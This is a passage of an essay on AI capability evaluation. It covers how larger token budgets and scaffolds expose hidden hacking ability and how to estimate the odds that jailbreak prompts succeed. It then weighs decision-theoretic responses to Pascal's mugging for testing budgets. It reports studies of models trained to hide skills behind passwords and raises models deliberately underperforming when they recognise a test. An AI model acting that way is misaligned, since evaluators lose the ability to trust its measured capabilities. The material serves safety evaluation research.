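The AI Security Institute's earlier tests missed a good deal of models' hacking ability, which can be dangerous. The institute used to allow 2.5 million tokens for each task in its set of short hacking exercises. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.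 About 8% of the tasks were not solved by any model until the limit reached 10 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper by the institute's researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of models with token limits far above the usual ones. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so the 14-hour figure may be too low as well. Newer models also made better use of a high limit than older ones. If so, a fixed limit hides more of what models can do as they improve.

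Starace (2026) had expected a more capable model to depend less on its scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, more than for the two weaker Claude models, but changed that of GPT-5.5 by only about 6 points. The simplest scaffold had slightly different tools from the other two, which may explain some of these differences.

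Even changing one instruction can help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) told an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without advice about the task. This raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The agent also used more tokens, so the extra thinking may have mattered more than the instruction.

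### When a new scaffold adds little

Other tests found hardly any gain. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared scaffolds on two models and found differences of 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

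METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that, contrary to a common assumption, AI models did not do much better in their developers' polished coding tools than in METR's own simple scaffolds. METR usually uses these scaffolds to measure how long a task a model can complete. Opus 4.5 did about as well in Anthropic's Claude Code as in METR's basic loop, and GPT-5 probably did slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold, though neither difference was statistically significant.

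Raising the token limit can also stop helping. McFadyen and colleagues gained about 12 points on difficult mathematics and on a broad test of expert knowledge by going beyond the usual limits, but only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier set of programming tasks. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual limit for the programming tasks was already 16 million tokens, compared with 64,000 for the expert questions.

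In these results, the large gains mostly came when a test had deprived the model of something it needed, such as memory or time. Once a model has those things and a decent set of tools, another scaffold usually changes the cost more than the score. So a developer who has tried only a bare prompt should expect to be missing a lot of the model's capability, but less after trying several good scaffolds with generous limits. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds for every skill, but it gives the developer more evidence than Pascal has about the mugger.

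*The Elicitation Game* reports that researchers trained models to hide skills unless given a password, and that other prompts still brought out some of those skills. This is encouraging, but a model trained to hide a skill may not be much like one that only needs a better scaffold.

### Small averages and large exceptions

An average effect can be small even when the effect on one model is large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

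The score fell partly because map-reduce split up the multiple-choice questions, so most of the copies never saw the choices. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two versions were marked differently. So the lower score doesn't show that splitting up the work made the models more dangerous.

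The average also hid changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras measured safety scores rather than capabilities, but capabilities could vary in the same way, and an attacker would choose whichever combination of model and scaffold worked. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes average performance, which requires a large sample, from the best an agent can do with enough resources and help with incidental obstacles. The 0.3% figure for programming tasks describes averages, so it doesn't rule out a scaffold that makes a particular task possible.

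### From the record to a probability

A developer can use this record to estimate p roughly. Suppose that one new scaffold in five raises scores by at least 10 points, and that the model has a 1 in 20 chance of being within 10 points of a dangerous level. If the two are independent, the chance that the next scaffold reveals a dangerous capability is about 1 in 100. Suppose also that the chance that somebody would otherwise have found a similar scaffold, wanted to use it and got past every other defence is 1 in 1,000. Then p is about 1 in 100,000.

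For a disaster that would cost $200 billion, a round of testing is then worth $2 million, twice the assumed price. For one that would cost $10 billion, it is worth $100,000, a tenth of the price, and the developer should stop. These inputs are made up, but a developer could replace the first with a count of past scaffolds and the second with the model's scores. The third is harder to estimate, though people can use evidence from crime, computer security and medicine to argue about it. The resulting probability is far higher than those that make Pascal's mugging strange.

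### What ten thousand failures show

The developer also has the results of its own tests. Suppose that testers make 10,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. Let q be the chance that one such attempt succeeds. The chance of 10,000 failures in a row is (1 − q)^10,000, and this equals 5% when

q ≈ 3 / 10,000.

If the success rate q were higher than 3 in 10,000, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in their 10,000 attempts. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on q, and the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of failures is known as the rule of three. A rate that low would still allow about 3,000 successes if users sent the model 10 million similar requests.

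The bound is the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well, so it isn't a best guess. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that does give one. After n attempts with s successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After 10,000 failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next prompt works at 1 in 10,002. But the rule assumes that, before the tests, every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. This gives no weight to the simplest explanation of the failures, that the model can't do the task. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the starting assumption, with the same 10,000 failures in every row.

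| Belief before the tests | Chance of at least one success in the next 10 million attempts |
|---|---|
| Every success rate is equally likely | 99.9% |
| 99% chance that the model lacks the skill; if it has it, every success rate is equally likely | About 1 in a million |
| 99% chance that the model lacks the skill; if it has it, one attempt in a million succeeds | About 1 in 100 |

In the second row, the failures are strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a model with the skill would very probably have shown it by then. In the third row, they are almost no evidence, because even a model with the skill would fail all 10,000 attempts 99% of the time. So the developer can't estimate the probability from the test results alone. They also need some idea of how easy the skill would be to bring out if the model had it, and the record of past scaffolds helps with that.

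All of these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of hacking skills, found that agents that failed a task overwhelmingly failed it again on a second attempt without guidance, because they tended to repeat similar mistakes. Suppose the 10,000 failures came from 100 prompts with 100 attempts each, and every attempt with the same prompt was bound to end the same way. The testers would have only 100 independent results, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.03%.

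Testers can also learn from how often they are surprised. During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. It is approximately

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose testers sort everything a model does in 10,000 attempts into kinds of behaviour, and 40 kinds turn up only once. The chance that the next attempt shows something new is then about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. If nearly all the kinds have turned up many times, the testers have probably seen most of what these prompts can produce. But the estimate doesn't show whether the next new behaviour will be dangerous. It also falls to zero if no kind turned up exactly once, which is more certainty than the tests can justify. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort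 the behaviours, much as a probability threshold depends on how finely one divides up the risks.

### Counting near misses

Scoring a prompt only as pass or fail loses information. A prompt that works once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly fail a single try, as will a prompt that never works, but the first is a warning. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use prompts with a small chance of working to predict what will happen when many more people use a model.

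They begin by measuring, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by generating many answers, or more cheaply by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. They then convert each probability P into a score,

−log(−log P),

which spreads out the very small probabilities. They keep only the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity, so that a score only one query in 1,000 reaches is further along than a score one in 100 reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line. They fit the line, extend it to the number of queries they expect after release, and turn the score back into a probability.

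Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10^-6 chance of working and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the points lie on a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks what remains by a third.

| Number of queries | Expected chance that the best one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
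| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see only failures. The forecast is that a million users might still find a query that works quite often. Even if no query works that often, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can be high, because many small chances add up.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted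 a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is quite good for predicting events that nobody has seen, but some errors were much larger, and the average across all the tests was a factor of about 50. Most of the tests also looked only for one particular sentence or a telltale word, such as "bleach" in instructions for chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the best request would work more than half the time. Jones and colleagues were mainly predicting when a model's refusals would fail. It isn't clear that the method would work for a skill that takes hours and a good scaffold, such as breaking into a network, where a near miss is harder to measure.

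### Attackers don't draw prompts from a hat

All these methods assume that the prompts people use later will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt, and they took the test requests and the later ones from the same source.

Real attackers keep what works and tell each other about it. In the earlier example of a skill hidden behind a password of eight random letters, testers who try 10,000 random passwords have about a 1 in 21 million chance of finding the right one, and they could correctly conclude from the rule of three that random passwords almost never work. But if one person learns the password and posts it online, everyone who reads the post will succeed on the first try. Attackers can also learn from failure. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that started again with advice drawn from their failed attempt did better than agents that started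 again without it. A bound on the success rate of random attempts therefore doesn't limit what a determined person can do, so the developer also needs results from testers who adapt.

Methods also improve. The AI Security Institute points out that tokens are getting cheaper, so more people will be able to afford an attack that takes 50 million tokens, even without new methods. A developer can allow for this by adding an expected gain based on past improvements, but results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the gain is sometimes enormous.

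A model might also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, as Mahran feared. Even a million failures would then be weak evidence of what it would do outside the test.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. METR found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A bug in Starace's experiment made many runs with two of the scaffolds fail, and counting those runs as wrong answers halved the apparent effect of the scaffold on Opus. Both teams noticed their errors, but others may have missed similar ones.

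Suppose a model has a 1% chance, before testing, of having a dangerous capability, and that if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a set of tests would miss it however many times the testers repeated them. Then no number of failures to find the capability can bring the chance that the model has it much below 1 in 100,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives no figure but similarly holds that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods can't give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks.

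### Two hundred and forty billion rounds

For a loss that includes everyone alive, the break-even probability was 1.25 × 10^-11. If past rounds of testing were independent and alike, the rule of three shows how many failures it would take to confirm that the chance of success is lower than this:

3 / (1.25 × 10^-11) = 240 billion rounds.

At one round a second, that would take about 7,600 years. At $1 million a round, it would cost $240 quadrillion, three times the value we put on the lives of everyone on Earth. The total cost is always three times the loss L, because the developer needs 3 × L / c rounds and each costs c. Confirming the threshold by failed tests alone is therefore never worth the money, even for a loss of $10 billion.

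Fortunately, the stopping rule doesn't require a developer to confirm anything with 95% confidence. It uses the developer's best estimate of p, and that estimate can fall much faster. Suppose again that there is a 99% chance that the model lacks the skill, and that if it has it, every chance of a round finding it is equally likely. With each failed round, it becomes less likely that the skill is there, and also less likely that the next round would find it if it were. After n failures, the chance that the next round finds the skill is roughly

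0.01 / n².

This chance drops below 1.25 × 10^-11 after about 28,000 rounds, which would still cost $28 billion. But finding the skill averts the loss only if the skill would otherwise have led to it. Few people want to kill everyone, and many things could stop them. If the chance that the skill would lead to the loss is therefore 1 in a million, the developer can stop after 27 rounds.

The figure of 27 depends on assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. In particular, the model might have the skill but reveal it very rarely. If only one round in a billion would find it, p starts at 1 in 100 billion, and by the stopping rule even the first round isn't worth running, although there is a 1% chance that the model has the skill. More rounds of the same kind would be a waste, so a developer in that position should spend the money on a different kind of test, or on protection that works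 whether or not the model has the skill.

Whether to release the model is a separate calculation, with a much less extreme threshold. If withholding the model would forgo $10 billion of benefits, the risk of human extinction justifies withholding it only if the chance that release causes extinction is above 1 in 8 million. The possibility of flawed tests left a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model has a hidden dangerous capability. If that capability had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction, the total risk would be 1 in 100 million and the developer could release the model. If it had a 1 in 10 chance, the total risk would be 1 in a million and the developer should withhold the model or add safeguards.

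None of this helps unless the possible loss has an upper limit. If that limit is the death of everyone alive, it helps a good deal, but the decision then depends on how likely a dangerous capability is to end in disaster, and repeating the capability tests won't clarify that.

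## Whether the responses are principled or ad hoc

Most people decide not to pay the mugger before they know what is wrong with his argument. A developer who wants to release a model may feel equally sure that endless testing is wrong, and also stands to make money by stopping. So it's fair to ask whether anyone would accept a given response if they weren't trying to avoid a conclusion. Philosophers of science call a change to a theory ad hoc if it serves only to avoid an unwelcome result, and nothing else supports it or follows from it.

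### Bread and planets

The philosopher Karl Popper worried that scientists could protect any theory from refutation by adding exceptions. According to Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Popper asked whether a hypothesis added to save a theory could be tested on anything other than the result that prompted it. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, distinguished three faults in such a hypothesis: it might predict nothing new, its new predictions might be unconfirmed, or it might not fit the way the research programme normally develops its theories.

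Real cases don't fit Popper's test very well. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Michelson and Morley tested for it and found no sign of it. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they are moving. This idea had a further consequence, which a later experiment refuted. Yet Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial".

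Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Until they found Neptune, those irregularities were their only evidence, but apparently nobody called the idea ad hoc. Schindler attributes this to Newton's theory, which gave astronomers a good reason to expect a planet. Physicists who proposed that moving objects shrink had no such support from an accepted theory.

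Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, defines a solution in philosophy or science as ad hoc if it doesn't diagnose how the problem arose, or if there is no good explanation of why it works, provided it's reasonable to ask for these things. For example, in August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone with a theory that all bread nourishes could add "except in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951", which is true but doesn't explain what was wrong with the bread. It is much better to say that the bread contained ergot, a poison.

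"Never pay Pascal's mugger" resembles the exception for Pont-Saint-Esprit. It is probably right, but it doesn't identify the mistake in the calculation. A more general rule, "Maximise expected value, except when a tiny probability would dominate", has the same problem. It is like the rule Smid discusses, that every description picks out a set except when this leads to a contradiction, which avoids a whole family of paradoxes without explaining any of them. Few rules are simpler than never paying, so simplicity isn't enough to make a rule principled, although Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, describes a suggestion that simpler hypotheses are less ad hoc.

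An ad hoc hypothesis can still be true. Planck assumed that energy comes in fixed amounts because the assumption fitted measurements of the radiation from hot bodies, and physicists spent decades looking for a theory to explain why. Schindler therefore thinks using an ad hoc hypothesis is acceptable when nothing better is available.

Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concludes that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful because scientists apply it according to taste. Schindler replies that scientists could then patch up any theory they liked and nobody could object. Taste may explain some of the disagreements, but the two accounts of the bread differ in a practical way, since a baker could learn what to look for from only one of them.

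### Altering beliefs to save a decision rule

The leverage penalty is the response most often criticized as ad hoc. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls it "a crude hack". On this account, people had already settled what they valued, so they changed the probabilities to stop the multiplication from giving crazy results.

Houshalter, in *Against Expected Utility*, makes the objection more general. Houshalter calls the probability function "sacred" because the probability of an event should depend on what you know, regardless of what you want. Houshalter considers values less sacred but also rejects a cap on utility, because someone close to the cap would refuse a 99% chance of saving 2,000 people if it came with a 1% risk of losing 1,000. One commenter fairly objected that the cap in this example was far too low.

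Houshalter blames the decision rule instead, and suggests choosing the policy with the best median outcome, the one in the middle when the possible outcomes are ranked from worst to best. This rule gives no weight to the mugger's threat, but it also gives none to a 40% chance that a single release will kill everyone. To address this, Houshalter would judge a policy over all the decisions a person will ever make. If a developer plans 100 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63%, so the median future contains a catastrophe and the rule counts it. If the risk per release is 1 in 1,000, the total is only about 10%, and the rule gives it no weight however many people would die. Houshalter presents the median rule as a first attempt, and it seems worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

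One of Yudkowsky's two defenses of the penalty is Hanson's argument that only a few people can each control the fates of many others. This is a claim about the world that someone could accept without ever having heard of the mugger. It also provides the kind of diagnosis Smid asks for, since it implies that the original calculation left out how rare such positions are.

Yudkowsky's other defence is that a usable prior must let expected values converge, meaning they add up to a definite total. This is harder to accept as a reason for a belief, because the lack of a total is inconvenient but isn't evidence about how many people a stranger can hurt.

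Some defenders compare the penalty to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, two sequences remain possible, one ending in heads and one in tails. The chance of heads on the next toss is therefore still 50%, and you have learned nothing about it. To learn from experience, you have to start out favouring simple patterns, and you can't justify this by experience without arguing in a circle. So everyone already uses a prior that they chose partly because they can't learn without it.

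Mathematicians do something similar. Smid describes Penelope Maddy's view that the axioms of set theory don't have to follow from an intuitive idea of a set. They only need to be simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, free of contradiction. But unlike an axiom of set theory, a prior can make someone misjudge evidence, as the Muggle did with the hole in the sky.

Usefulness also isn't a reason to choose the leverage penalty in particular, because many other priors would make the sum converge, and so would a cap on utility. If beliefs, values and a decision rule together give no answer, at least one of them needs to change, but the failure doesn't show which.

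A bad decision can still be a symptom of a bad belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bookmaker could sell them a bet on each and be sure to make a profit. The bets would only expose an inconsistency that was already in the probabilities. Similarly, the mugging could be a good reason to re-examine a prior, but we would then need to find a fault in the prior itself.

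One argument for the penalty doesn't depend on how we make decisions. The probabilities of all the possible numbers of people at stake must add up to 1. If the chance that exactly N people are at stake were at least 1 / N for every large N, the total would be infinite, because ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. The probability must therefore be below 1 / N for most large numbers. But numbers that are far enough apart can be exceptions. Suppose you assign a probability of ½ to 10 people, ¼ to 10^10, ⅛ to 10^100, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, but the expected number of people is infinite. Muggers choose this kind of round number, so the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 can't justify the penalty by itself. The defence still depends on Hanson's argument, which is good enough to show that the penalty isn't purely ad hoc.

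### Putting the tool down

Perhaps the theory doesn't need to be repaired. Beckstead and Thomas offer a choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, adds a fourth option, which is to stop treating formal decision theory as the standard of rationality. A formal theory is a simplified model of good decision-making. Physicists rely on both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and it's reasonable not to apply both to every problem. People also made rational decisions for hundreds of thousands of years without any formal theory.

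Schwitzgebel adds that even enthusiasts often admit that the theory breaks down for infinite values, and that real life may involve them. Standard physics suggests that almost every action has infinitely many good and bad consequences, which would make its expected value infinity minus infinity. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks we can rationally disregard the theory's results when probabilities are low enough, and his view deliberately sets no precise cutoff.

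Giving up formulas isn't ad hoc by Smid's definition if Schwitzgebel is right that demanding more would be unreasonable. Chappell objected in the comments that giving them up doesn't get rid of the problem, because anyone with a settled disposition to accept or refuse each of the devil's trades will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that it's reasonable not to settle the matter in advance. He argued that a life of 10^500 years is almost inconceivable, and that it isn't clear the person at the end of it would still be you. Meeting the devil would also upset so many of your beliefs that you can't know now what would be most reasonable to do.

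This seems a good answer to the devil, but it is much less helpful to a developer, who may have to decide about a new model every few months and publishes rules for doing so in advance. The number of people now alive is also one that we can understand. Schwitzgebel's example of a threshold for ignoring small probabilities is 1 in 10^30, far below the break-even probability of 1 in 80 billion. Schwitzgebel may therefore be right that nobody owes the mugger a general theory, but the developer still needs a way to decide about catastrophes on Earth.

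### Three claims and four tests

Suppose a developer can afford one more round of testing and hears three claims. Claim A is that some prompt might make its new model cause a catastrophe. Claim B is that a particular scaffold raised an older model's score on a hazardous task from 20% to 35%, and nobody has tried that scaffold on the new model. Claim C is Claim A with a possible loss a million times larger.

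A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* described a case much like A, in which an AI might wonder how many strange passcodes to utter because one could unlock a higher level of physics. If the possible reward is large enough, the AI falls into Pascal's mugging without anyone making it an offer or threat.

The table gives invented figures for the claims. A and B both involve the death of everyone now alive, which we value at $8 × 10^16. Given the evidence for B, the next round is a thousand times more likely to avert the loss than it is for A.

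| Claim | Chance that the next round averts the loss | Size of the loss | Expected value of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 billion | $8 × 10^16 | $8 million |
| B | 1 in 10 million | $8 × 10^16 | $8 billion |
| C | 1 in 10 billion | $8 × 10^22 | $8 trillion |

A good response should put B ahead of A because B tells the testers what to try, which makes the next round of testing more likely to be useful. This ranking doesn't imply that a catastrophe involving this scaffold is more likely than one involving any method at all, which would be impossible. How much B improves the chance of a useful test depends on the quality of the evidence. If the older model made 20 attempts with each scaffold, a rise from 4 successes to 7 could easily be luck, but luck could not explain a rise from 200 to 350 with 1,000 attempts each.

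A good response also shouldn't put C first just because somebody wrote a bigger number. Another of Yudkowsky's readers complained that people start from the belief that paying the mugger is wrong and then look for reasons, so they would reject the mugging even if paying were right. The requirement about C assumes less than that, because C should still move up the list if there is evidence that the loss could be a million times larger.

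We can also judge each response by four tests. It should have a reason that doesn't depend on the mugging, and its conclusion should change when the evidence changes. It should reach the same conclusion when someone describes the same possibilities differently. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that it would be absurd for a choice to depend on exactly how the options are offered. Finally, a response should give a usable answer when the stakes are no larger than the Earth, because a developer has to decide what to do at that scale whether or not anyone solves the puzzle about 3^^^^3 people.

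### How the responses do

| Response | Independent reason | Follows the evidence | Same verdict when redescribed | Usable at Earth's scale | Order of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every possibility in full | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losses are limited | Partly | C, B, A |
| Cap the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | B first with a low cap, C first with a high one |
| Leverage penalty | Yes | Partly | No | No | B first, unless there is evidence for C's extra lives |
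| Shrink estimates, using a bell curve | Yes | No | No | No | A, B, C |
| Complexity penalty | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear, but C first if its multiplier is a googol |
| Ignore chances below 1 in a billion | Partly | No | No | Partly | B first, A and C ignored |
| Ignore unsupported possibilities | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | B first |
| Test for named threats | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | B first, if the task is on the list |
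| Estimate the probability from data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | B, then A, with no figure for C |
| Treat decision theory as optional | Yes | Yes | No fixed verdict | Partly | B first, the rest left to judgement |

Counting everything in full puts C first because a millionfold increase in the loss outweighs a thousandfold difference in probability. The reply that called the leverage penalty a hack warns that people can fool themselves this way as well as each other. Someone who would benefit from a larger answer will probably find a reason to write a larger exponent. An analyst who wants a bigger testing budget has an incentive to raise the exponent, while one who wants an early release has an incentive to lower it.

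A cap stops C from ranking first only if it is low enough. With the formula given earlier and a cap of $8 × 10^16, a round is worth $4 million under A, about $8 million under C and $4 billion under B. If the cap is $10^30, to allow for future people, C counts almost in full and ranks first. Savage's theorem is a good independent reason to have some cap, but not to choose the lower one. A developer who chose the lower cap only to stop C from ranking first would be making an ad hoc choice, even though having a cap is principled.

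The leverage penalty barely affects A or B, because testers already have plenty of evidence that they work at an AI company. Its effect on C depends on who the extra victims are. C involves 8 × 10^15 lives, and you need about 53 bits of evidence to believe that you can affect that many, compared with 33 for everyone now alive. If the extra lives belong to our descendants, Yudkowsky thinks that looking around the room provides far more than 53 bits. If they are in another universe, there is no such evidence, and the penalty cancels C's advantage.

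The penalty can also change with the threat. A penalty that counts people has no effect on a threat to torture one person for 3^^^3 years. Yudkowsky sometimes counts centuries of life instead, which deals with that threat but not with a threat of a single moment of pain 3^^^3 times more intense.

Shrinking estimates with a bell curve makes the opposite mistake. Suppose, as before, that rounds of testing are typically worth nothing after costs, give or take $1 million. Suppose also that the errors in the estimates for A and C are as large as the estimates themselves, while the error for B is only half its estimate. The adjusted values are then about $123,000 for A, $500 for B and 12 cents for C. This keeps C from winning, but it also ranks B below A despite B's better evidence, because any very large benefit is extremely improbable under the bell curve. Using the logarithm of the value avoids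 this, but then the result depends on which scale the developer uses.

The complexity penalty has a good reason behind it, but it isn't much use here. Cancelling a factor of a million takes 20 bits, and describing the number may take about that many, so the penalty may or may not be large enough. A googol would take 332 bits to cancel but far fewer to describe. B also takes longer to state than A, so without the older model's results the penalty would count against B.

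A threshold of 1 in a billion seems to give the right order, since B is above it while A and C are below. But dividing the work differently can reverse the order, as it did with batches of prompts. If the developer plans twenty rounds of testing for C as a single programme, the programme has a 1 in 500 million chance of averting the loss and counts in full. If the developer splits the round for B into 1,000 equally useful parts, each part has a 1 in 10 billion chance and is ignored.

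Ignoring unsupported possibilities handles B and C well, because B comes with evidence and C adds only a number. It handles A less well. It is well supported that new scaffolds keep revealing abilities that earlier tests missed, and this is a reason to take A seriously, even though "some prompt might make this model catastrophic" sounds like pure speculation. A developer who applies this policy honestly therefore has to give A some weight, but the policy provides no way to decide how much.

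Testing for named threats has its own justification, since nobody can prepare for an attack without some idea of who might carry it out. But a developer's list may include a break-in by criminals using a model and omit the same break-in by the model acting alone. New evidence about an unlisted threat may also have no effect until somebody revises the list.

Estimating the probability from data works best for B, but the developer can't just add 15 points to the new model's score, because the same scaffold can help one model much more than another, as Starace found. The estimate also depends on what the developer compares the scaffold with. Past results suggest a small gain if it resembles earlier coding scaffolds, but it might help a great deal if it gives the model a memory it previously lacked. The data don't support the extra factor of a million in C, because they come from tests of what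 models can do, and such tests don't measure how many people a catastrophe would kill.
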